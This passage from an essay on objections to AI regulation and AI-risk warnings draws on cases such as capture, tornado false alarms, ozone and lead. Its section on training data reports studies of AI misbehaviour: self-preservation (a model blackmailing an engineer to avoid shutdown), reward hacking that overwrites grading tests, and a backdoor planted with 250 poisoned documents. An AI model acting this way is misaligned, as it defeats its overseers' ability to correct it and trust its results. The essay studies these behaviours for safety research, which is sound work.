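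Ball argues that nobody knows yet whether AI companies will resemble utilities, which sell much the same product at low margins, or Standard Oil, which dominated its market. If they become like Standard Oil, the greatest danger may be the companies' power, and a law written to stop rogue AI would address the wrong problem. It might even make things worse, because open-source models could spread power more widely and safety rules could make them too difficult to release. A government that acted early could then bring about, in his words, "the world that we do not want".

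This is a perversity objection with a clear mechanism, but Ball acknowledges its weak point. He says open-source AI may turn out to be terrible, and then rules that discouraged it would have been wise. If we are that unsure how open-source AI will turn out, we can't be confident that early rules will lock in the wrong arrangement. Waiting can also lock in an arrangement, because a company that has grown enormous without rules will be better placed to resist them later.

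The damage a rule does depends heavily on how hard it is to change. Ball expects laws based on training computation to become outdated and would prefer to regulate companies instead of models. SB 53 combines the two approaches. The EU's AI law lets the Commission adjust its computation threshold without new legislation, and the US government rewrote its chip restrictions after a year. Other rules are harder to change, such as the EU's data protection law, which is still based on the text that legislators agreed in 2016.

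In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson argues more broadly that new technologies from the printing press onward have provoked wonder, then fear, then bad laws, and that courts can usually deal with new harms under old principles such as fraud and negligence. One of his examples is direct evidence that a law can favor large firms. A 2024 Mississippi law makes social media platforms verify their users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor to the major platforms, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, another small competitor, said it didn't have the means to comply.

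The general pattern is much weaker evidence, since it would count against any law on any new technology. Relying on the courts is also a particular problem for catastrophes, because no company could pay the damages for a pandemic. Ball grants that markets, insurance and liability may not handle very rare disasters well, and that governments are better placed to do so.

He has also changed his mind in response to evidence. He opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53, because new models that reason step by step before answering had impressed him. He favors measures that would be useful in many possible futures. His objection is therefore about timing and design, and a legislator could address much of it by requiring a review of each threshold every two years or by letting the rules expire unless the legislature renews them.

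### Do safety rules protect the leading companies?

Vance's charge that the AI companies' proposals are a "Trojan horse" resembles an older argument about regulation. In 1971 the economist George Stigler concluded that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves its interests.

If complying with a law costs every AI developer $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 10% for one that earns $100 million. The large company might willingly pay that to get rid of a smaller competitor. An exemption for small companies, like the one in SB 53, removes most of the large company's advantage. Anthropic supported SB 53 with the exemption, which is some evidence that it wasn't trying to use that law against startups.

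Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, which is also some evidence against the capture theory. Perhaps they hoped for a weaker federal law or disliked the liability. But if strict safety rules greatly benefited the leading companies, more of them should have wanted this bill.

The timing of Anthropic's call for a slowdown is weak evidence of its motives, because it fits a cynical explanation and an innocent one about equally well. The company made the call in June 2026, at about the time it filed to sell shares to the public, and critics are suspicious because a company whose rivals have to slow down may be worth more to investors. But investors in AI companies are paying for growth, which a slowdown would reduce, and a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to be open about the dangers of its product. The policy Anthropic asks for is better evidence than the timing. A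 limit on the speed of frontier research restricts the leaders first and gives the companies behind them a chance to catch up, whereas a costly license would keep newcomers out.

An agreement between the leaders could still benefit all of them. Imagine two AI companies that each spend an extra $10 billion a year on research only because the other does. If both stop, each saves $10 billion without losing customers to the other, but customers get worse models than they would have had. Chatbot subscribers made a similar argument in a lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to the Associated Press, they regard the company heads' public support for slowing down as an illegal agreement between competitors.

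The subscribers probably can't win the case with public statements alone. Under American antitrust law they have to show that the companies made an agreement, and several people can say similar things without one. The law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, even if they would profit from it. But the subscribers' worry isn't absurd. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of delaying a safety technology, pollution controls, by agreeing not to compete in developing it, and the companies settled.

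The suit also makes it harder for companies to coordinate their pace, whatever the court decides. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Sacks was right that a company can slow down alone without permission, but companies that agree to limit their speed risk this kind of lawsuit.

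Drafts, emails and lobbying records could help confirm capture by showing that a leading company proposed a clause that weakened its own duties or raised its rivals' costs, and that legislators adopted it. The lawsuit may reveal some of these documents if it gets far enough. Another sign of capture would be a company campaigning for a safety law and then fighting to remove the exemption for small developers.

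The other evidence would come from the market. If a law entrenches the leaders, their share of sales should rise after it takes effect, compared with their share in places without such a law, and stay higher. Fewer new companies should enter, and those that give up should be able to point to costs the law imposed. Johnson and colleagues found that the leading website vendors' share rose, but the rise lasted to the end of the year only in advertising. Nobody has yet found such a rise after an AI safety law, but these laws are so new that this is only weak evidence against entrenchment.

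Even a rule that clearly benefits a leading company may be worth having. DuPont had good commercial reasons to accept an international ban on CFCs. It held patents on promising substitutes, and the phase-out replaced an old product that was becoming less profitable with new ones that few competitors could make. The ban still ended most production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. An AI law should likewise be judged by whether it makes dangerous failures less likely, which can't be inferred from a rise in Anthropic's market share.

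## Warnings that speed up the danger or use up trust

A public warning about AI imposes no compliance costs on companies and doesn't push research abroad, so most objections to laws and pauses don't apply to it. Critics worry instead that a warning may attract people to build AI by advertising how powerful it could become, or may irritate its audience into caring less. They also worry that people may ignore the next warning if the harm doesn't happen, and that writing about dangerous AI might teach models to be dangerous, because AI companies train them on text from the internet.

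### Companies founded by worried people

In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for about two decades, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people can.) Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

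Altman may have been teasing a critic, but Yudkowsky did introduce DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, their first major investor. One of those founders, Shane Legg, said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. But Legg hardly needed Yudkowsky to tell him about AGI. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The toxoplasma of AGI doom and capabilities* points out that Legg popularized the term, and suspects that Legg and Yudkowsky came out of the same circle of people.

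The evidence on OpenAI is better, because Musk's lawsuit against Altman made many of the founders' private emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he preferred that someone other than Google do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", and a month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

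Google had bought DeepMind the year before, and Musk feared what it might do. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that he worried that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's other founders, told him by email that they shared the worry. Tech Emails lists that email among the exhibits in the case.

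These emails are better evidence than anything the two men have said since they fell out. Still, Altman was asking for help from someone who had publicly called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, so he had good reason to stress safety whatever he believed. The argument clearly worked on Musk, who told the founders to announce $1 billion in funding and promised to cover whatever others didn't, though by OpenAI's account he gave less than $45 million.

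On 2 January 2016 a correspondent whose name is blacked out raised the perversity objection with Musk, saying that giving AI research away would not solve the safety problem and "may increase the risk to the world". Sutskever answered that OpenAI could share less of its science as it came closer to building AI.

Anthropic has a similar history. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, largely because they wanted to put more weight on safety. In 2023 Anthropic said that it did not want to speed up AI capabilities, and that it had trained a first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Anthropic is now one of the leaders in the race that worried its founders.

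A warning about AI leads a listener to start an AI company only if the listener also holds certain other beliefs. Altman expressed two of them in his first email, that nobody can stop AI and that Google is the wrong company to build it. Someone who accepts the danger but thinks governments could halt development has no reason to join in. So warnings are most likely to lead people to build AI when they come with a claim that the technology is inevitable.

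Without OpenAI, chatbots would probably have reached the public later, perhaps by a year or two, but that is a guess. Google researchers who had no particular worry about superintelligence published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017. By 2021 Google had also built a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but it didn't release it to the public. OpenAI pushed harder than anyone else to make models bigger, and ChatGPT's success made Google hurry out a competitor. The LessWrong commenter doubts that OpenAI was pivotal at all.

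Some people also think it's better to have worried founders in the lead than indifferent ones. DeepMind and OpenAI both funded alignment research before there was any commercial reason to. Yudkowsky disagrees and regards the launch of OpenAI as a disaster. The dispute is about whether OpenAI's safety work was worth the extra speed, and nobody has measured either.

Of the four complaints about AI warnings, this one has the best historical evidence, since several founders gave the danger of AI as their reason for building it. It is a weaker reason to keep quiet today. In 2010 hardly anybody funded the field, so one introduction to an investor could matter a great deal. Now money, power and status draw people to AI companies, and another essay about extinction will probably recruit very few more.

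### Einstein's letter and al-Qaeda's memo

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had drafted. It warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Roosevelt read it in October and set up a committee. The United States dropped two atomic bombs in August 1945.

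The letter did less than this sequence suggests. The committee began by giving physicists $6,000 for materials, and the work went slowly for almost two years. American officials became serious about a bomb in 1941, after a British study concluded that one was feasible. A large American program would probably have begun around then even without Einstein's letter.

The mistake was overestimating Germany. By 1942 the German army had decided that it couldn't get a bomb in time to affect the war, and Germany never came close. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known this. Szilard's fear was reasonable in 1939, when nobody outside Germany could check. But the letter is as much a precedent for Altman's email as for Yudkowsky's warnings, because Szilard and Altman both feared a technology and decided to build it before someone worse did.

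Keeping quiet can also reveal a secret. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that the work had become secret because it was military, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

The al-Qaeda case is a clearer example of a warning that reached the wrong audience. In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, bought a computer in Kabul that al-Qaeda members had used. It held an April 1999 memo about chemical and biological weapons by Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. Al-Zawahiri wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them", by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make. American officials had been saying so. In November 1997 the defense secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television to show how small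 an amount of anthrax could devastate a city.

Al-Qaeda then recruited a Pakistani microbiologist and set up a laboratory near Kandahar. The laboratory is not known to have produced a usable weapon before the American invasion ended the project. The memo is one man's explanation of his group's decision, and al-Qaeda might have had the idea anyway, since the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. Still, it is unusually direct evidence, because Zawahiri had no reason to flatter or blame the Americans in a private memo.

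The warnings helped al-Qaeda because they told a hostile audience something it didn't know and could act on. Some AI warnings could do the same. A detailed public account of how a chatbot helped somebody make a pathogen would be useful to a terrorist. A warning that superintelligence might escape human control would be much less useful, since a terrorist can't build superintelligence. But governments can build it or pay companies to, and they might conclude from the warning mainly that AI will decide who holds power.

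### Do frightened people dig in?

Psychologists have spent decades testing a claim that many people who write about risk have heard, that fear doesn't work because frightened people stop listening. *Appealing to Fear*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, covered 248 samples and more than 27,000 people. Most of the experiments were about health. For example, one group would see a frightening message about smoking, and a comparison group would see a milder message or none.

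Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages worked moderately well. On average, the messages moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who saw one ended up further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group. Messages that also told people what they could do about the danger had about twice the effect of those that didn't (0.43 against 0.21). The researchers looked for conditions under which fear backfires and found none.

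Somebody who reads that AI may cause human extinction can't do much about it alone, whereas a smoker can stop smoking. AI warnings may therefore belong with the weaker group of messages unless they include something to sign, vote for or ask a politician to do, but being weaker doesn't mean they backfire.

The idea that people hold a belief more firmly when it is challenged also comes from the "backfire effect", which Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010. They gave students a news article in which President Bush suggested that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Some versions added that inspectors had found no stockpiles. Conservatives who read this correction were more likely to believe Iraq had the weapons than conservatives who hadn't. The result became famous, although the samples were small.

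Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tried to produce the effect on a large scale. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), they tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people, and none reliably backfired. On average, people of all political leanings moved towards the facts. Nyhan and Reifler later worked with Porter and Wood on a study of corrections to claims by Donald Trump. His supporters readily accepted the corrections and went on supporting him. So people can accept a fact without changing their politics, and a warning that fails to change votes hasn't necessarily backfired.

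Some direct evidence about AI comes from Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), who ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, showing them news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained the larger concern. This counts against the common jeopardy objection that talk of extinction distracts the public from the harm AI already does.

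These experiments mostly measure what people think just after reading something. They don't show what would happen if politicians made AI risk a party issue, so that voters rejected a warning because of who gave it. That took years with climate change. It hasn't clearly happened with AI, since politicians in both American parties have called for moratoria on data centers.

### Tornado warnings

American tornado records allow a test of whether false alarms make later warnings less effective, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf. About three-quarters of the country's tornado warnings are false alarms, and the proportion varies from place to place. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Where the recent proportion of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado of the same strength killed 12 to 29% more people and injured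 14 to 32% more.

This is the best evidence that false alarms lead to deaths, but it doesn't imply that forecasters should warn less. A forecaster who wants fewer false alarms has to wait for stronger signs of a tornado, and so gives people less time or misses some tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter estimated that the two effects are about equally large, so forecasters would need better forecasts to reduce casualties and couldn't do it simply by trading one error for the other.

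But when JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) later surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States, they found that a county's actual false-alarm rate didn't predict whether people took shelter. Residents also had little idea how often local warnings were false. The survey relied on people's reports of their own behavior, which can be inaccurate, whereas Simmons and Sutter counted deaths. Still, if residents don't know the false-alarm rate, it's unclear how it could be causing the deaths, and something else about those places may be responsible.

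Unlike tornado warnings, warnings about AI catastrophe usually have no date. A county may get several tornado warnings a year, and everyone knows within an hour whether the tornado came. AI warnings without a date can't plainly fail. People can still get tired of them, but nobody has measured whether they are.

### Warnings that look false because people acted

People who distrust warnings often list earlier ones that they say proved false. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner checked such lists for a 2013 report by the European Environment Agency. They collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms in health or environmental regulation. They judged only four to be false alarms: the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a blight of American corn. In most of the other cases, the danger was real, scientists hadn't settled the question,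 or nobody had regulated anything.

The review shows that people are careless about calling something a false alarm, but four out of 88 is not the rate at which warnings are false. The cases came from critics' lists, not from a sample of all warnings, and an unsettled case may still turn out to be a false alarm. The agency also published the report to defend precaution.

People can understandably overestimate how many warnings are false, because a warning that prevented a disaster can look like a false alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments act on 100 warnings, of which 40 concern real dangers and 60 are false. Their action prevents the harm in 30 of the 40 real cases. The public then sees 10 disasters and 90 cases in which nothing happened. Someone who counts all 90 as false alarms will think 90% of warnings are false, when the true figure is 60%.

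If people act on a single warning and no disaster follows, the absence of disaster is weak evidence that the warning was false. It raises the chance of that from 60% to 60 ÷ 90, or 67%. If nobody had acted, the absence of disaster would have proved the warning false.

Looking at people who ignored a warning can help show whether the precautions were needed. Before 2000, programmers warned that many computers stored years as two digits and would fail at the turn of the century. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. The faults were real, but countries such as Italy, which prepared much less, also had few problems, which suggests that a good part of the spending was unnecessary. The 1976 swine flu is a clearer case. The virus appeared at an army base and had apparently stopped spreading there months before the government began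 vaccinating some 40 million people, so the vaccine can't have stopped it.

The same check works on OpenAI's early warning about its language model GPT-2. In February 2019 the company held back the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. Many researchers mocked the decision, and OpenAI released the model that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The delay probably wasn't what prevented misuse, because two graduate students had put a copy of similar size online in August and no wave of abuse followed. The warning about GPT-2 seems to have been a false alarm, although machine-written spam did become common once models improved.

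Amodei's September 2026 warning about a swarm of AI agents will be harder to judge. AI companies have tightened their security since he wrote, which may be why no swarm has taken over the internet if none has by September 2027, but skeptics will call the warning a false alarm. The most useful evidence will be the companies' records of what their safeguards stopped. The warning was sound if those records show agents repeatedly trying and failing to break out, and probably wasn't if they show hardly any attempts.

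### Stories about dangerous AI as training data

AI systems may learn bad behavior from warnings about it, an objection that applies to no other technology. A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text (pretraining), and developers then train it to behave as a helpful assistant (post-training). If much of the pretraining text describes AI systems that deceive people and seize power, the model may learn that this is how an AI behaves. The researcher Alex Turner made this argument in 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, warning of the "dark irony" of creating evil AI because people worried that AI would be evil.

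In January 2025, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* reported a direct test by Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic. They wrote documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking, without showing how to do it, and trained models on about 150 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this text. In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% of responses. Training instead on documents that said Claude never cheats lowered it to 3.5%. The worst behavior, such as overwriting the tests that graded the model's code, disappeared after realistic post-training, and the milder effects shrank.

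Hu and colleagues used documents about one named model and one bad habit. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closer to the real question by training small models from scratch on different mixtures of text. They gave each model thousands of dilemmas, each offering a choice between one aligned and one misaligned action. Some dilemmas came from well-known warnings. One, about whether an AI would make its successor loyal to itself, drew on *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

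| Text the model learned from | Misaligned choices before post-training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% |

The drop from 45% to 31% is the best evidence that existing writing about AI does some harm. But the filter removed about 9% of all the text, including science fiction and neutral or favorable discussion of AI, so we can't tell how much of the harm comes from warnings. A model that picked answers at random would score 50%, so scores of 45% and 51% seem to reflect the lack of a consistent preference more than a preference for bad behavior. The documents about bad AI made no difference on a second set of dilemmas, which the added documents didn't cover.

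After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about bad AI chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train away when the model has learned a clear concept of it. However, some models that were trained on the documents about bad AI only late in pretraining were still worse after post-training.

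OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a repeat of the test on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. Researchers trained copies of the model on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents. One copy was trained on documents about good AI, another on documents about bad AI, and a third skipped this step. The researchers then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. On dilemmas like those in the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In most tests of ordinary conversation, the good-AI and bad-AI copies did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the copies did not differ significantly on average.

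Anthropic got more lasting results by training on documents about good AI behavior. In 2025 it had found that Claude, in a fictional scenario, would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. For *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% of trials. In a smaller model, the gains from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

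After this, Anthropic told the public that the blackmail was mainly due to internet text that portrays AI as evil, as Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reported. The experiments don't quite establish that, because Kutasov and colleagues added good text but never removed the bad. Good text could reduce blackmail even if bad text hadn't caused it. They also found that Claude misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI in it wasn't named Claude, which suggests that a model falls back on what it has read about AI in general when its training as Claude doesn't cover the situation. Even so, they blame science fiction, not the people who warn about AI, and they blame gaps in Anthropic's own safety training at least as much.

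Later training can also override what a model has read. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, taught models to assign trading ships either by a charter of fair rules or for maximum profit. A model that had read 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the time when its practice examples fitted both motives. When 2% of the examples favored profit, it followed the charter only 13% of the time. Reading still helped when the practice examples followed the charter but never illustrated two of its rules. The model obeyed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that hadn't read about them.

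These results weaken the case for making AI safe with uplifting stories and, to some extent, the concern that warnings make it more dangerous. If a little post-training can undo the effect of 190 million tokens of text, it can probably undo much of the effect of gloomy text too. But the ships are a toy case, and post-training doesn't cover the situations people worry about most. Hu and colleagues also found that if later training rewarded cheating, models trained on text about Claude's cheating became more preoccupied with reward than models that weren't.

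### What one more essay adds

The AI Futures Project has a stake in the question because people have told it to stop publishing scenarios like *AI 2027*. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, it replies that one more story would make a negligible difference. Figures from Tice and colleagues allow a rough check. They added about 5.5 billion tokens about bad AI to a model's training data, equivalent to a million 4,000-word essays. This raised misaligned choices by six percentage points on the dilemmas closest to the added text and not at all on the others. If the effect is proportional to the amount of text, one essay's effect is far too small to measure.

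A text's influence on a model may not be proportional to its share of the training data. Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025) found that 250 doctored documents were enough to plant a hidden fault in a language model, whether the model was small or 20 times larger. But the fault was producing gibberish after a particular trigger phrase, which is much easier to teach than a general disposition. The AI Futures Project concedes that a scenario could matter more if it were so accurate that an AI recognized itself in it, and that texts about a specific, named model may be riskier than texts about AI in general.

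AI companies can also deal with the problem much more easily than writers can. They can leave selected texts out of the training data or add good examples. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding good examples worked better than filtering, but it lowered scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. Many of those examples described an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. The people who wrote them needed to know which harmful actions to describe, and they took them from published warnings about AI.

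Turner doesn't conclude that people should stop writing. In the comments on his post, he calls it an empirical question, says that public discussion will do some harm if the effect is strong and companies do nothing about it, and guesses that AI risk is worth talking about anyway. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues from the reward-hacking experiment that people should say less in public about threats that are new, hard to think of and potentially catastrophic. That is sensible advice, but the al-Qaeda memo is a better reason for it, because nobody can filter what terrorists read the way AI companies can filter their models' training data.

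## Claims that warnings and restraint change nothing

If Yudkowsky's warnings helped create OpenAI, as Altman said, warnings can change a lot. But a more common complaint about warnings and rules is that they change nothing. People who say this usually mean that nobody will listen to the warning, nobody can enforce the rule, or somebody will build the technology anyway.

Restraint can save lives even when somebody will build a technology anyway, as is often the case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology will kill 10,000 people a year from its arrival until defenders learn to prevent the deaths, which they will do in 2040 whatever happens. If it arrives in 2030, it will kill 100,000 people. A rule that delays it until 2033 will save 30,000 of them.

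But if the defenders can't start until they have the technology, and then need ten years, the same rule only postpones the 100,000 deaths by three years. So whether a delay is futile depends largely on whether people can prepare in the meantime. Amodei thinks they couldn't have in 2023 but can now.

Restraint can also change what form a technology takes. People still have refrigerators, for example, but new ones don't contain CFCs.

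### Useless or harmful, but not both

Sunstein notes that people often object to climate policy by saying that one country's emissions cuts will do no good. People make the same objection to an American pause in AI development when they say that China will build advanced AI regardless. Many of them add that a pause would let China dominate the future.

As Hirschman noted, a measure can't both change nothing and make things worse. The claims that restraint changes nothing and that it makes things worse can both be true only because the first is about when somebody builds superintelligence and the second is about who does.

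The futility objection also assumes that people's actions hardly affect events, while the backfire objection assumes that they can have large effects. Someone who thinks that chips and money determine the pace of AI can't also blame one man's essays for speeding it up by years.

Suppose a critic thinks a measure has a 70% chance of doing nothing, a 20% chance of preventing 100 accidents and a 10% chance of causing 150. On average, the measure then prevents 20 − 15 = 5 accidents. The 70% chance of doing nothing makes the measure less important, but it doesn't affect whether the measure does more good than harm.

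Dunn observes that an audience has to believe much less to accept a futility argument than a perversity argument, but futility also gives them a weaker reason not to act. If a warning costs almost nothing, expecting people to ignore it is a poor reason to keep quiet. Futility is a much better objection to a pause that would cost billions of dollars.

### Ozone: thirteen years from warning to treaty

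In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) reports that the warning drew little immediate reaction. Later that year the two chemists called for a ban on CFCs in products such as hairspray and deodorant. Consumers began boycotts, and the United States, Canada and a few Nordic countries phased out CFCs in spray cans, but most other countries did nothing.

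Spray cans and similar products accounted for about 58% of CFC sales in 1976, so banning CFCs in them was a substantial measure. But companies kept finding new uses for CFCs and expanding old ones, and over the next decade this growth offset the reduction. Most of the growth would presumably have happened without the bans too, on top of the emissions from spray cans, so it would be a mistake to call the bans futile because total emissions hadn't fallen.

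Governments agreed in March 1985 to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer, but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported an unexpected hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, 26 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. Rowland told Times Higher Education that in December 1973 he would have called such a treaty within 13 years "not very likely" (*A warm weather warning*).

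Willi and colleagues calculated what would have happened if governments had acted in 1975, using substitutes and methods that the researchers judge to have been feasible then. The concentration of ozone-destroying chemicals would have peaked about 20% lower over the middle latitudes and 30% lower over the poles. The ozone layer would recover about 20 years sooner, and the Antarctic hole about 25.

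By 1975, industry had already released so many CFCs that even acting then would not have prevented the ozone hole. A critic who concluded from this that nothing was worth doing would still have been wrong.

The treaty's effects are also slow to appear. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the United Nations weather agency (WMO), reports that by 2025 ozone-depleting chemicals above Antarctica had fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole. If current policies continue, scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

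The size of the ozone hole in a single year can be misleading. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes the 2026 hole's size to unusual weather. At its largest, that hole covered 10.5 million square miles. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

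### Lead and tobacco: a much longer wait

In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died after making tetraethyl lead, a new additive that helped car engines run smoothly. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison people in cities. The manufacturer suspended sales. The US Surgeon General appointed a committee, which examined about 250 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and found no cases of poisoning from the fuel. Sales resumed in 1926.

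The committee had only a few months, too little time to detect slow poisoning, and it asked for further research. Industry paid for most of that research over the next 40 years. According to Green Car Reports, companies including General Motors funded studies that created a false impression of safety. Critics were easy to dismiss without independent evidence of harm. Our World in Data dates the first clinical studies showing the fuel's toxic effects to 1969.

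In the 1970s, the car industry gained its own reason to give up leaded petrol. To meet new limits on other pollutants, carmakers began fitting catalytic converters, which lead ruins. The United States therefore required filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from 1974, and it began to reduce the lead in other petrol to protect people's health. Between 1976 and 1980, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third, closely following the fall in the amount of lead used in petrol. This result helped persuade the government to remove nearly all the remaining lead from petrol.

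Japan became the first country to ban leaded petrol completely, in 1986. Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline* reports that leaded petrol still made up more than half of the world market in 1996 but had almost disappeared by 2007. Algeria, the last country to sell it, ran out in July 2021. *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* (Kannampilly, 2021) reports that the UN Environment Programme estimates the end of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. If that is roughly right, ending its use one year earlier, when most countries still used it, could have prevented about a million premature deaths.

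Tobacco companies had no such reason to give up their product. In 1950, studies in the United States and Britain linked smoking to lung cancer. The companies spent the following decades disputing the evidence, and one of them wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". When the Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, cigarette consumption per American adult fell by about 3%. By 1966, consumption had regained more than half of that loss.

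The lasting decline came later, with anti-smoking advertisements, higher taxes and bans on smoking indoors. The share of American adults who smoked fell from 42% in 1965 to about 11% in 2023. Theodore Holford and colleagues estimated in 2014 that tobacco control had prevented 8 million early deaths in the United States since 1964, while smoking had still caused 17.7 million. By their estimate, then, these efforts prevented about 31% of the early deaths that smoking would otherwise have caused.

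| Hazard | Early warning | First major restrictions | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1974 | American ban on most spray cans, 1978; treaty, 1987 | 4 years; 13 years |
| Leaded petrol | 1925 | American limits on lead, mid-1970s | About 50 years |
| Cigarettes | 1950 | American ban on broadcast advertising, 1971 | 21 years |

### What made people act

All three warnings met resistance from companies with a lot to lose. Whether scientists outside the industry could measure the harm seems to have mattered most. Satellite images of the ozone hole made the danger obvious, and blood tests did something similar for lead. In the 1920s nobody had a comparable measurement for the general public.

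It also helped if companies could sell something else. In 1986 DuPont, with its substitutes for CFCs, dropped its opposition to phasing them out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan made a massive environmental mistake. Trump is repeating it, only worse* (2018). Oil companies could sell unleaded petrol, but cigarette companies had no safe cigarette to sell, and their customers were addicted.

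Negotiators were also already discussing an ozone treaty when scientists reported the hole, so governments could respond through existing talks. The measurement made the proposal urgent, and governments signed the treaty in 1987, before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the hole.

These cases refute the claim that nobody ever listens to warnings, but they don't show how often people do. They are famous partly because somebody eventually acted, and there may be many sound warnings that nobody acted on. The delays are also a problem if dangerous AI is coming soon. If Amodei is right that a swarm of agents could do enormous damage within a year, a warning that takes 13 years to work is practically useless.

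### Bans that people broke, and bans that held

Some critics accept that governments may listen but doubt that they can enforce anything. Their best example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. It banned the development and possession of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and at about the same time began greatly expanding its secret program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

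The treaty was therefore futile for about 20 years in the country that mattered most. It also did little to restrain the United States, which had already given up its biological weapons in 1969. It may have kept other countries from starting programs, but most of them had little interest in weapons that are hard to aim and could infect their own troops. It did help make the weapons disreputable, so that even governments that had them denied it, but this effect was small compared with the treaty's goal.

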